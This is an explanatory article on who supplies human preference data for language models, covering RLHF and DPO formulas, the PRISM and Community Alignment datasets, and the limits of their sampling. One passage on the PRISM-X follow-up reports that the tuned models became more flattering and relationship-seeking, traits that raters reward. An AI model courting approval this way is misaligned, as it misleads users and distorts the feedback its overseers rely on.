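# Human preference data for language models collected across countries

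## Who rates the answers that language models learn from

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A model trained only to predict text is an erratic assistant, so developers tune it further on people's judgements of its answers. Preference data record these judgements by showing which of several model answers, called candidate answers, a person chose, ranked higher or rated better. The people who judge the answers are called raters, and they may be contractors, paid panel members or volunteers.

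For years, the raters described in published research were few and came from few countries. Newer collections are broader. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gathered ratings from people born in 75 countries, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 raters living in five countries. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has asked members of the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Other organisations have run discussion forums and repeated polls on AI across many countries. To treat any of this as evidence of what people in a country want from a language model, one has to know who the raters are, how they became raters and what exactly they judged.

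### From one choice to a tuned model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which raters compared short summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. One post came from a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, who was coming along. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentioned doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It covered more of the post, but the woman had never said she had doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B accurately mentioned her fear of crying and giving offence but left out most of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this as a hard case; over the whole training set, raters agreed with each other 72% of the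 time.

A reward model turns such choices into numbers. It is a language model with an altered output: for a given prompt and answer it returns a single score, r. Training ties the scores to the choices through a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The gap between two scores is the log odds that a rater will prefer the first answer. Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) averaged over all comparisons. Taken alone, the seven votes on the wedding post fit best when P is 4/7, which gives A a slight lead of r(A) − r(B) = log(4/3), or about 0.29.

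Most comparisons do not get seven votes. Stiennon and colleagues collected only one judgement for most of theirs so that they could cover more comparisons, but a single record of "A over B" does not show whether other raters would have disagreed. Public datasets often record only which answer was preferred. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such dataset, which Bai and colleagues released in 2022 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each entry is a conversation with two possible final turns, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

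In this formula, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. The reward model r takes a prompt and an answer as inputs, but not the rater's identity. It therefore gives each answer a single score even when raters disagree, and that score is fitted to the choices of the particular group of raters who supplied them.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it in place of a human, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this would drive the model towards text unlike anything the raters had judged, where the scores are worth little. So Stiennon and colleagues optimised the score minus a penalty:

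R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being tuned gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. About forty raters first wrote example answers, then ranked four to nine candidate answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

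Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the model that does best on the penalised reward above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

and since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, the last term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then take the place of the scores, and developers train it directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The raters matter exactly as much as before, because the records and the formula are the same.

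Both routes treat a recorded choice as a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, form views on the spot from whatever cues are at hand, and interpret the same question differently. When they excluded the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The size of these shifts must depend partly on the cutoff for inconsistency. Still, a 4–3 split like the one over the wedding post could reflect two views of what a summary is for or be mostly noise, and seven votes are too few to tell which.

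### The first raters

Kirk and colleagues compiled what five early and widely used studies reported about their raters. Two were the OpenAI studies, two came from Anthropic (one by Bai and colleagues, one by Ganguli and colleagues), and one came from DeepMind, where Glaese and colleagues built a dialogue model called Sparrow. The table follows their compilation except for the two OpenAI studies, where it uses the original figures.

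| Study | Raters who gave details | Where they were from |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino, 5% each South African, Serbian, British, Turkish and Indian |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 of about 40 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, the rest from seven other countries |
| Bai and colleagues | 28, who gave over 80% of the feedback | all in the United States |
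| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 of 324 | all in the United States |
| Glaese and colleagues | 533 | all in the United Kingdom |

The percentages are less reliable than they look because so few people answered the surveys. Those in the InstructGPT survey are consistent with 18 answers to the nationality question, so the American 17% would be three people. For the summarisation study, Kirk and colleagues give different figures from the original, 60% for the United States and 7% for the Philippines. The original percentages are consistent with 20 people, including nine Americans and six Filipinos. The later ones are consistent with 15 people, including nine Americans and one Filipino, so counting one Filipino instead of six would explain the whole discrepancy. Kirk and colleagues also head their table "countries of residence", although both OpenAI surveys asked about nationality.

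The usual picture of raters as all American holds for the two Anthropic studies but not for InstructGPT, at least among the half of its raters who answered. Even so, the choices of raters selected and trained as OpenAI's were mainly record how well they applied the company's idea of a good answer, rather than Bangladeshi or Filipino preferences. Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's contractors with a screening test, part of which measured how often a candidate's rankings and flags for sensitive text agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Raters then followed detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Stiennon and colleagues went further by giving raters regular feedback, keeping those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissing the weakest. By the end, their raters agreed with the researchers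 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their approach, describing the model as aligned to the stated preferences of their raters and researchers rather than to any broader notion of human values.

Practice differed between companies. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues recruited prolific US-based workers from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and later from the freelancing site Upwork, and did not filter them by agreement. Community Alignment reversed the older approach by asking raters to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric (a list of criteria for scoring an answer) or a guess at what the company might value.

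Two tests by Ouyang and colleagues support the argument that a small pool of raters does little harm. In the first, a second group of raters, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. In the second, the researchers split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. This is decent evidence that the tuned model was not merely fitted to the tastes of a few individuals. But both groups of raters came through the same two hiring channels, and only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgement, with another 8% or so asking for opinion. People in different countries may well agree on whether an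 email is well written and disagree on abortion, and these tests provide almost no evidence about the second kind of question.

Language and schooling also narrowed the pools. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that raters were expected to have a good education and excellent English. Every Sparrow rater who gave details had a university degree. Much less is public about the raters behind later commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that OpenAI discloses few details of how it collected feedback. Anthropic stated for Claude 3 that several data work platforms engage and manage the people who do this work, and it made a similar statement for Claude 4. Academic work can still draw on a familiar set of countries. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 61 raters of ten nationalities compared answers to moral dilemmas,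 and 56 were British, American, Canadian, Australian or South African.

### Rating an answer, stating a wish, describing one's values

Surveys of values, or of attitudes to AI, don't show which answers a population prefers, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. PRISM helps to show the difference because the same people answered questions about all three. For values, they described their core beliefs and guiding principles in life, such as what they would want to teach their children. For attitudes to AI in general, they rated how far they agreed that "it is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". For preferences, they rated an actual answer to something they had just typed, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Only these last ratings are preference data, and only they fit the formula above, which needs at least two answers to one prompt.

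Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between how important people said a quality was in the survey and how important they said it was when explaining their choice of an answer. They suggest that the conversation, the models on offer or the design of the task may account for some of this. Even if most people in a national survey put honesty first, we can't tell from that which of two answers about a sick relative they would pick. Preference data that record only the choice have the opposite weakness, because they don't show why people made it.

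### Kinds of sample

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If a statistical office draws 1,000 names at random from a register of a million adults, each adult has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and the office can use this to calculate how far the sample's average is likely to be from the population's. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, so each person's chance of selection is unknown. The early contractor pools were convenience samples, and the 19 people who filled in the optional InstructGPT survey were volunteers from one of these pools.

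Many newer studies recruit from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up online for paid studies. PRISM recruited through a company called Prolific. Researchers who accept the first people to respond get a convenience sample, while those who keep admitting people until the sample matches the population on chosen traits get a quota sample. PRISM includes samples from the United Kingdom and the United States matched to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, which Kirk and colleagues call census-representative.

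The phrase is fair for those three traits, apart from some skew that the researchers found afterwards and partly corrected. But the panel is not a register of the whole population, because only people who had joined a website for paid studies could fill the quotas. A 70-year-old who had never heard of such a site had no chance of selection. The quotas were also limited by who was on the panel. Every African member who met PRISM's entry conditions, fluent English and residence in the country of birth, lived in South Africa.

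### Ways of counting countries

PRISM's 1,500 raters were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For 179 of them, the country of birth and country of residence differ. Nineteen raters gave Nigeria as their country of birth and nine gave India, but none lived in either country. Twenty-three of the countries of birth have only one rater each. Community Alignment counts countries by residence and the early OpenAI surveys count them by nationality, so the country totals for these datasets are not directly comparable. Residence suits questions about the people who would use a model in a country today, while country of birth is a closer guide to upbringing, though someone may have left as an infant.

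About 99% of the text in PRISM is in English, because the instructions were in English and participants had to be fluent in it. In Mexico or Japan, that requirement selects an unusual part of the population. The earlier InstructGPT data had the same mismatch between the language of the text and the raters' countries. At least 96% of its prompts were in English, but most of the raters who gave a nationality were Filipino, Bangladeshi or from other countries outside the English-speaking West.

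These counts don't measure culture. Researchers often group countries into regions to get enough people for a comparison, but the people in a group may not represent the whole region it is named after. Kirk and colleagues warn against treating such groups as cultures. In their own data, 94% of the raters in PRISM's "Middle East" group were from Israel.

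## The PRISM dataset and its raters from 75 countries

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023. As far as they know, it was the first dataset to link ratings of model answers to a detailed survey of the people who gave them, so researchers can check whether ratings vary with age, religion or country of birth. But most of the 75 countries have only a handful of raters, too few to compare them reliably.

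### What each participant did

Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer because the task did not work on phones. It took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. The survey opened with a short introduction to AI language models and some questions about participants' experience with them. Of the participants, 78% had used one directly and 10% were not familiar with them at all.

Participants then wrote what Kirk and colleagues call a constitution, two to five sentences telling an imaginary model how it should always behave and what they did not want to see from it. "Factual" was the most frequent adjective, with 221 uses, compared with 113 for "accurate".

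Participants also used sliders to rate how important eight qualities were in a model. Helpfulness and factuality both averaged 89 out of 100. Reflecting "my values or cultural perspectives" averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. These scores roughly followed a bell curve, which would put about a third of participants below 28 or above 80.

The raters were divided on whether a model should share their values. Some of the spread may come from the wording, which combines personal values and culture in one item. But free-text comments from 332 participants suggest real disagreement as well. One person wanted sensitivity to indigenous views, another wanted Western cultural norms, and others wanted answers that would challenge their opinions. Someone who wants to be challenged could give the values item a low score and still care a great deal about how a model handles moral questions.

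After the survey, participants had six conversations, two of each type. In an unguided conversation, they could ask about anything. In a values-guided one, they raised something important to them, such as religion, work or family. In a controversy-guided one, they picked a subject on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. The participant chose the type and typed an opening message, which the system sent to four models drawn at random from 21. The system dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds, so some people saw fewer than four answers.

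Raters scored each answer with its own slider, and the system stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 that they did not see. Three people who asked whether God exists received the same one-word answer, "yes", from Flan-T5, a Google model. One rated it 71 and the other two rated it 17. Eight people who typed "hello" received the same offer of help, and their ratings ranged from 21 to 100. That range may reflect differences in how people used the slider as much as differences in taste.

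Participants continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. From the second turn, they rated two of its answers at a time, which differed only because of randomness in text generation. At the end, they rated how well the model had done on qualities such as factuality and creativity, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. They also described in their own words what was good, bad or missing.

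PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers, which Kirk and colleagues call utterances. Only 30,049 of these ratings come from opening turns, where participants compared different models, so less than half of the dataset is useful for studying which kind of model people prefer. The other 38,322 come from comparisons between two answers by a model that the participant had already picked, and these scores were higher and closer together. The usual count of 1,500 raters includes 104 people who completed the survey but had no conversations.

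The researchers instructed the models to keep answers to about 50 words, to limit rater fatigue and keep length from affecting the ratings. The models mostly exceeded this limit, and answers averaged 89 words. In a regression on the opening-turn ratings, every extra 100 characters was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher, and a refusal with a score about 9 points lower. All the features of style and wording in that regression together explained under 6% of the variation in scores.

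Kirk and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the task. A participant who is paid to chat might pick an offensive model because it is more fun to argue with, even if they would never want it as an assistant. The researchers also write that, in hindsight, it might have been wiser to have participants rank the answers, or to collect both rankings and ratings.

### Where the raters came from

The PRISM appendix names 74 places of birth, counting Hong Kong separately from China. The total reaches 75 only if "Prefer not to say" counts as a country. Likewise, the appendix names 37 countries of residence, and the total reaches 38 only with that response included.

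Kirk and colleagues recruited through 33 studies on Prolific, 23 of which covered European countries other than the United Kingdom. About 100,600 Prolific members were eligible, meaning they spoke fluent English and lived in the country where they were born, and 70% of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Some people born in Nigeria or India but living elsewhere were included because their details on Prolific were wrong or out of date. The pool for Asia had only 32 members, so the researchers ran a single study for the whole continent outside the Middle East and recruited 18 people.

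To keep the biggest national pools from swamping the rest, the team capped each country at 100 places. The exceptions were the United States and the United Kingdom, where they wanted samples that matched the census. Those two studies supplied 386 and 341 people, or 48% of the total. By region of birth, the sample looks like this:

| Region of birth | Raters | Largest national groups |
|---|---|---|
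| United States | 338 | |
| Europe without the United Kingdom | 313 | 19 from Spain, fewer from every other country |
| United Kingdom | 292 | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | 69 from Mexico, 63 from Chile |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | 65 from Australia, 64 from New Zealand |
| Africa | 118 | 91 from South Africa, 19 from Nigeria |
| Asia without the Middle East | 60 | 9 each from India, Japan and South Korea |
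| Middle East | 50 | 47 from Israel |
| Northern America without the United States | 50 | all from Canada |

One more rater was born in Tonga, and three did not give a country.

The Asian group is the weakest of these. Only 18 people in PRISM, wherever they were born, lived in Japan or South Korea, and nobody lived in any other Asian country outside the Middle East. So at least 41 of the 60 Asian-born raters lived elsewhere, and the group's ratings come partly from emigrants. Some religions are also poorly represented in the sample as a whole. Half of the participants described themselves as non-religious, while only 31 described themselves as Muslim and five as Hindu.

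The two census-matched samples are better but still flawed. Kirk and colleagues aimed for 300 people in each. Two cyberattacks on the website interrupted some participants. Others took their places, and the team also kept everyone who came back to finish. Prolific also gives places to other groups when one group, such as people over 65, fills slowly. The researchers compared the samples with census figures for combinations of age, ethnicity and gender, and found that the American sample had too many white and middle-aged people.

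PRISM includes smaller subsets that match the census more closely, with 243 people for the United Kingdom and 230 for the United States. Some groups' shares of these subsets still differed from the census by up to about seven percentage points. An exact match was impossible with so few people, since one demographic group would have needed 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24. The matching also did not cover education, income or politics, any of which could affect what someone wants from an answer about abortion or immigration.

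### Who raises which topics

Because participants wrote their own opening messages, PRISM also records what people in different groups choose to discuss. Kirk and colleagues used software to group similar messages, which sorted about 70% into 22 topics. For each topic, they ran a regression to estimate how a participant's chance of raising it varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, holding the type of conversation constant.

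Of 638 coefficients for these identity traits, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected if identity had no bearing on topic. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to bring up gender and LGBTQ+ issues, and people over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25. People from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Raters in the Middle East group were more likely to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, as might be expected of a mostly Israeli group in late 2023.

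Those patterns are real, but they only weakly predict what a given person will ask. The regressions explained 3% of the variation on average and 11% at most, even including the effect of conversation type, which was strong. Most of the choice of topic seems to be personal or accidental, or to depend on things the survey did not cover.

The PRISM paper also identifies 273 clusters of nearly identical opening messages. The clusters average fewer than four messages each, so only about one opening in eight had a close match. In 84% of the clusters, the people who wrote the messages were at least as varied as a random group of the same size. The 14 people who asked "Does God exist?" came from every region, and half were religious. This supports the view that people from different backgrounds raise the same subjects, although the largest clusters are greetings.

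Raters rarely asked matching questions, which makes it hard to compare countries. If Mexican raters score a model lower than British raters do, they may dislike its answers more, or they may have asked it harder questions. A fixed set of prompts would separate these explanations. Kirk and colleagues chose free conversation because it is closer to how people use these models, and they accept that it complicates controlled comparison.

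### How model rankings move by region

To see whether groups prefer different models, Kirk and colleagues turned the opening-turn ratings into battles. If a participant rated one answer more than five points above another, its model won. Smaller gaps counted as ties. They then ranked the models with a method called pairwise rank centrality, which works like a walk between models. Start at any model i and pick one of the other 20, j, at random. Move to j with a probability equal to the share of battles that j has won against i, and otherwise stay:

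P(i → j) = (share of i–j battles won by j) / 20

Over many repetitions, the walk spends more time at models that beat strong rivals. A model's score is its long-run share of the steps. If every pair of models were evenly matched, each of the 21 would score 1/21, or about 5%.

The rankings changed when the researchers counted only raters from one region. Mistral-7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral, rose seven places among African raters. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell seven places in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. People could easily take such shifts as evidence that people from different cultures prefer different models.

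Rankings also shift between random groups of raters. Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, ranked the models, and repeated this 1,000 times. With groups of that size, the scores of the top ten models were fairly even. The table shows why. Its first three columns give their figures from the 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. The last column gives the standard 95% margin of error for two models that beat each other equally often, assuming the battles were independent.

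| Raters | Battles per pair of models | Raters per model | Margin of error for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 168 | 791 | ±8 points |
| 500 | 67 | 317 | ±12 points |
| 100 | 14 | 63 | ±26 points |
| 50 | 7 | 32 | ±37 points |

If each region lost the same share of people in this selection, about 50 Asian-born raters and 98 African-born raters remained. The ranking for Asia would then be based on around seven battles per pair of models, and a 5–2 record could easily occur by luck. These errors partly cancel out because each model faces 20 others. But the seven-place moves stand out because they are among the largest, and with 21 models and nine regional groups, some large moves will occur by chance. The middle of the ranking also shifted when the researchers changed the scoring method or the tie threshold.

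On this evidence, we can't distinguish Llama's fall in Asia from noise. Mistral's rise in Africa comes from a group about as large as the random samples that change the order of the top ten, and 77% of the African-born raters came from South Africa. PaLM's smaller fall in the United States is the most believable because it is based on about 280 raters. A direct test would be to draw many random groups of 50 and 98 people and count how often any model moves by seven places.

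Differences in what raters asked about, rather than culture, could cause a shift in rankings too large for chance. Zephyr-7B, another small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A region whose raters asked about different things would rank the models differently even if everyone had the same taste in answers. The mix of questions may also help explain why OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, often on coding and other practical tasks.

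The rankings are out of date because all 21 models are from 2023 or earlier. Developers had also tuned the models before any participant saw them, so raters could only express a preference among what these companies had chosen to offer. Later researchers have argued that the answers were too alike in the values they expressed.

### Whose choice, whose benefit

Tuning a model on one group's ratings affects everyone else who uses it. The ideal way to measure this would be to train one model on feedback from, say, 100 American men and another on feedback from 100 people from the whole American sample, then ask American women to rate both. Kirk and colleagues approximated this without training any models. They drew a random group of raters, picked the existing model that group rated highest on average, and calculated how well the rest of the population liked it. They did this separately for the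 American and British samples.

Groups of 100 people were less likely than groups of 10, 20 or 50 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than groups of 100 drawn from everyone in it. Groups of 100 white people appeared to make slightly better choices for the whole sample than mixed groups did, but worse ones for people who were not white. The average for a whole population can therefore improve while a minority loses out, especially when the sample overrepresents the majority, as this one did.

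The researchers also looked for a model that would satisfy most people and found none. Even the best model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside other models, usually three of them. That is well above the 25% or so expected by chance. The share of Americans whose favourite out of all 21 models was this one could only be lower than 45%.

These results show that the choice of raters matters within one country, even for traits as basic as gender and ethnicity. They provide little evidence about differences between countries, because only the American and British samples were suitable for the exercise. Kirk and colleagues also could not tell whether groups chose different models because they had different tastes or because they had talked about different things.

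### What later researchers have done with the data

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years later for *PRISM-X*, the most informative follow-up. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already tuned and tuned it further, once on everyone's pooled PRISM choices and once with an added set of numbers that the model learned for each individual. Participants chatted with both versions without knowing which was which. They also tried the original Llama and a model that received a written description of them in its instructions.

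People preferred both of the tuned models to the other two, but the individual version did only slightly better than the pooled one. The PRISM ratings from 2023 evidently still contained useful information about what these people liked, though most of the benefit did not depend on knowing who they were. Part of that benefit may have little to do with values, since the tuned models also became wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user, traits that people tend to reward in short tests. The study tested one method on one small model, with a few dozen ratings per person, so larger individual differences could still be found.

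The same researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulate each participant. It recovered the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements poorly, falling far short of how consistent people are with themselves. This result is relevant to *MVPBench*, a benchmark that Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built from PRISM. They describe its 24,020 items as reflecting the values of 1,500 users in 75 countries, but those users did not write or rate any of the items.

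GPT-4o generated the items in two steps. It first labelled participants' survey scores on seven qualities, such as creativity and safety, as "high" preferences if they were 80 or above and "low" if they were 60 or below. It then wrote new questions to fit each profile, each with one answer meant to match the person's preferences and one meant to contradict them. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a participant's creativity score of 57, just above the middle of the scale, became "low creativity". The same person's score of 29 for reflecting their values was not used, because that is the only one of PRISM's eight qualities that the benchmark leaves out. For this person, the matching answer said that education could help resolve the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians and the contradicting answer said that it has little impact, although none of the seven scores measured which view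 the participant held.

The results by country are weaker still. Liang and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched user preferences in 87.2% of cases for India, 5.6% for Brazil and 0% for Honduras, which they interpret as a failure to adapt to certain cultures. But PRISM has only one participant born in Brazil and one born in Honduras. The benchmark has three questions for each of its 8,007 records, and PRISM has 8,011 conversations, so each record probably represents one conversation. A participant with six conversations would then account for 18 questions, and one match out of 18 is 5.6%. Argentina, with two participants, fits the same pattern, since a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 91.7% there, which is 33 out of 36.

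Liang and colleagues also tuned Llama 2 models on this material, raising the models' score from 44% to over 99%. This shows that a model can learn the pattern GPT-4o followed in writing the preferred answers. Researchers would have to ask people in the 75 countries to find out whether they like the tuned models' answers.

Other projects stay closer to the original judgements. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) sampled 200 PRISM users who had held at least three conversations about values or controversies. To study the values in the answers these participants preferred, it used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to list the moral principles that each candidate answer endorsed. SPICA, a project listed in the survey article *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), borrowed scenarios from PRISM and collected new judgements on them from four groups of Americans, divided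 by party (Democrat or Republican) and by whether they regularly took part in religious life.

Papers that reuse PRISM can also misreport the size of its sample. *CuMA* (2026), which describes a method for adapting models to demographic groups, gives PRISM 8,016 participants instead of 1,500. The figure is again close to the number of conversations, which the researchers may have counted as people. If they also split the data by conversation for training and testing, the same rater could be in both sets, and the method would look better at predicting new raters' preferences than it is.

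PRISM is unsuitable for some purposes. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another preference dataset covering many countries, aimed to adapt models to particular nations and judged PRISM's nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil too few to train on. It compared its data with Community Alignment instead, which had 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil after it kept only the prompts that participants wrote themselves.

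## Whether the answers on offer include what people want

Some users who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would like an answer that draws on their faith, wishing them strength from its love and support, while others would prefer a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. To learn which users prefer which, a developer will usually have a model write several answers and ask people to choose. If all the answers are secular, a devout rater still has to pick one, and the developer will learn only that they liked, say, the warmest of four secular replies.

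This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue that a choice reveals a preference only if the options differ in the relevant way. They also claim that people differ in the values they want answers to express, but that models' answers mostly express the same values, even when the models come from different companies. If they are right, recruiting raters from more countries will not by itself capture how those raters differ.

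The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the options matter. Let s(a) be how religious answer a is, and let w be how much a particular rater wants religion in an answer. The gap between two scores is then

r(a) − r(b) = w · [s(a) − s(b)] + differences in everything else

If both answers are equally secular, the term in brackets is zero and w drops out. Every value of w then fits the recorded choice equally well, and adding more raters would not change that. This problem applies only to choices between answers. People can also show what they want by writing the answer they would have liked or explaining what was missing.

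### Two dimensions of values

To test their factual claims, Zhang and colleagues needed values on which people differ. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of many countries.

One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Those at the secular-rational end put less weight on these things and more on reason and individual choice. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values centre on economic and physical security, and people who hold them tend to have low trust and little tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values include environmental protection, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and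 gay people, and a say in political and economic decisions.

Researchers can place countries on a map with these dimensions as its axes. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a recent reconstruction covering 88 countries. It takes each country's average answers to ten survey questions, puts them on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of questions on which the countries differ most. The two strongest combinations, PC₁ and PC₂, become coordinates after a rescaling that matches the published map:

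x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38, y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01

The axes of such a map are therefore those that best separate countries on questions about topics like God, abortion and national pride. People's answers to these questions may not predict what they want from a chatbot. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the values carry over to concrete choices. It turned the survey's themes into dilemmas with two opposing answers, and people's direct survey answers predicted their choices for most of the values it covered. But those dilemmas were written to bring out values, and most chatbot requests are not. Zhang and colleagues found that, for everyday requests, the two dimensions did not account for differences between their five countries, though people within each country chose differently.

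### The survey in five countries

The researchers began with a pilot on Remesh, a platform where people write answers and vote on one another's. About 200 people in each country judged ten sets of answers and, for four other prompts, wrote the answers they would have preferred. The researchers considered four kinds of value difference, including individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions were the most useful for distinguishing people's preferences.

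For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. The 60 prompts covered everyday uses, such as "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. Each participant saw 20 randomly chosen prompts, translated where necessary, and picked one of four answers to each. Participants made 300,000 choices in total, or about 1,000 per prompt in each country.

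Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four answers in each set. One was its default reply to a request for a short answer. For the other three, the researchers asked it for short answers reflecting different perspectives on a value dimension, then picked one for each end of the dimension and one they considered balanced. They did this for all four dimensions and kept the dimension that best suited each prompt, based partly on whether the answers were clearly distinct and equally plausible. About 70% of the final sets varied on one of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

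This design is good for finding out whether people disagree when they have a clear choice of values, but it doesn't measure how often they would want such a choice. Someone asking about the Normans may have no wish for a traditional or a secular account until they see the two side by side. Participants also judged prompts that other people had written, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have used different criteria for their own prompts.

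### The popularity of the default answer

The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Since the national samples were the same size, roughly half of all the choices in the survey are missing from the main results.

Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it often gave people two options on that side and only one on the other. This is a fair reason to analyse the remaining choices separately, but it does not explain why the default was so popular. Two similar answers would normally split the votes of people who like that sort of answer, yet Americans chose the default most of the time. It may have read better, since the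 model wrote it to answer the question and wrote the other three to illustrate a perspective.

An appendix reports the results with the default answer, the one a standard model would have given anyway, included again. People's scores then shift towards self-expression, though a substantial share in every country remains in the survival half. On the other dimension, scores stay balanced between traditional and secular-rational. These results still support the claim that people vary, with the important qualification that people often liked the default answer best, especially in the United States.

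### How the researchers arrived at 41%

To compare people with models, the researchers scored each chosen answer 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival. A person's position on a dimension is the average score of their choices. In every country, these positions formed a single wide hump centred near "balanced".

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, which answered freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one from the survey and decided which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. The researchers used the same scoring to calculate each model's average position, and repeated the process 20 times per model. In English, nearly all the positions fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter of the chart.

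The 41% is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. If the lowest model scores were 0.5 for secular-rational values and 0.6 for self-expression, a person at 0.7 and 0.65 would count as aligned with the models, but a person at 0.9 and 0.4 would not. The figure does not mean that models satisfy 41% of people or that 41% of choices went to answers like theirs. One unusual model with low scores could raise it considerably.

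A more serious problem with the 41% figure is how few choices it rests on. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, and the average American chose something other than the default only five or six times, or about three times per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. If everyone had picked at random among the three other answers, 37% would have scored below the midpoint on a given dimension and 37% above it, forming much the same hump. About 40% would have scored at or above the midpoint on both, so if the lowest models scored close to the midpoint, which seems likely, random picking could produce a figure close to 41%.

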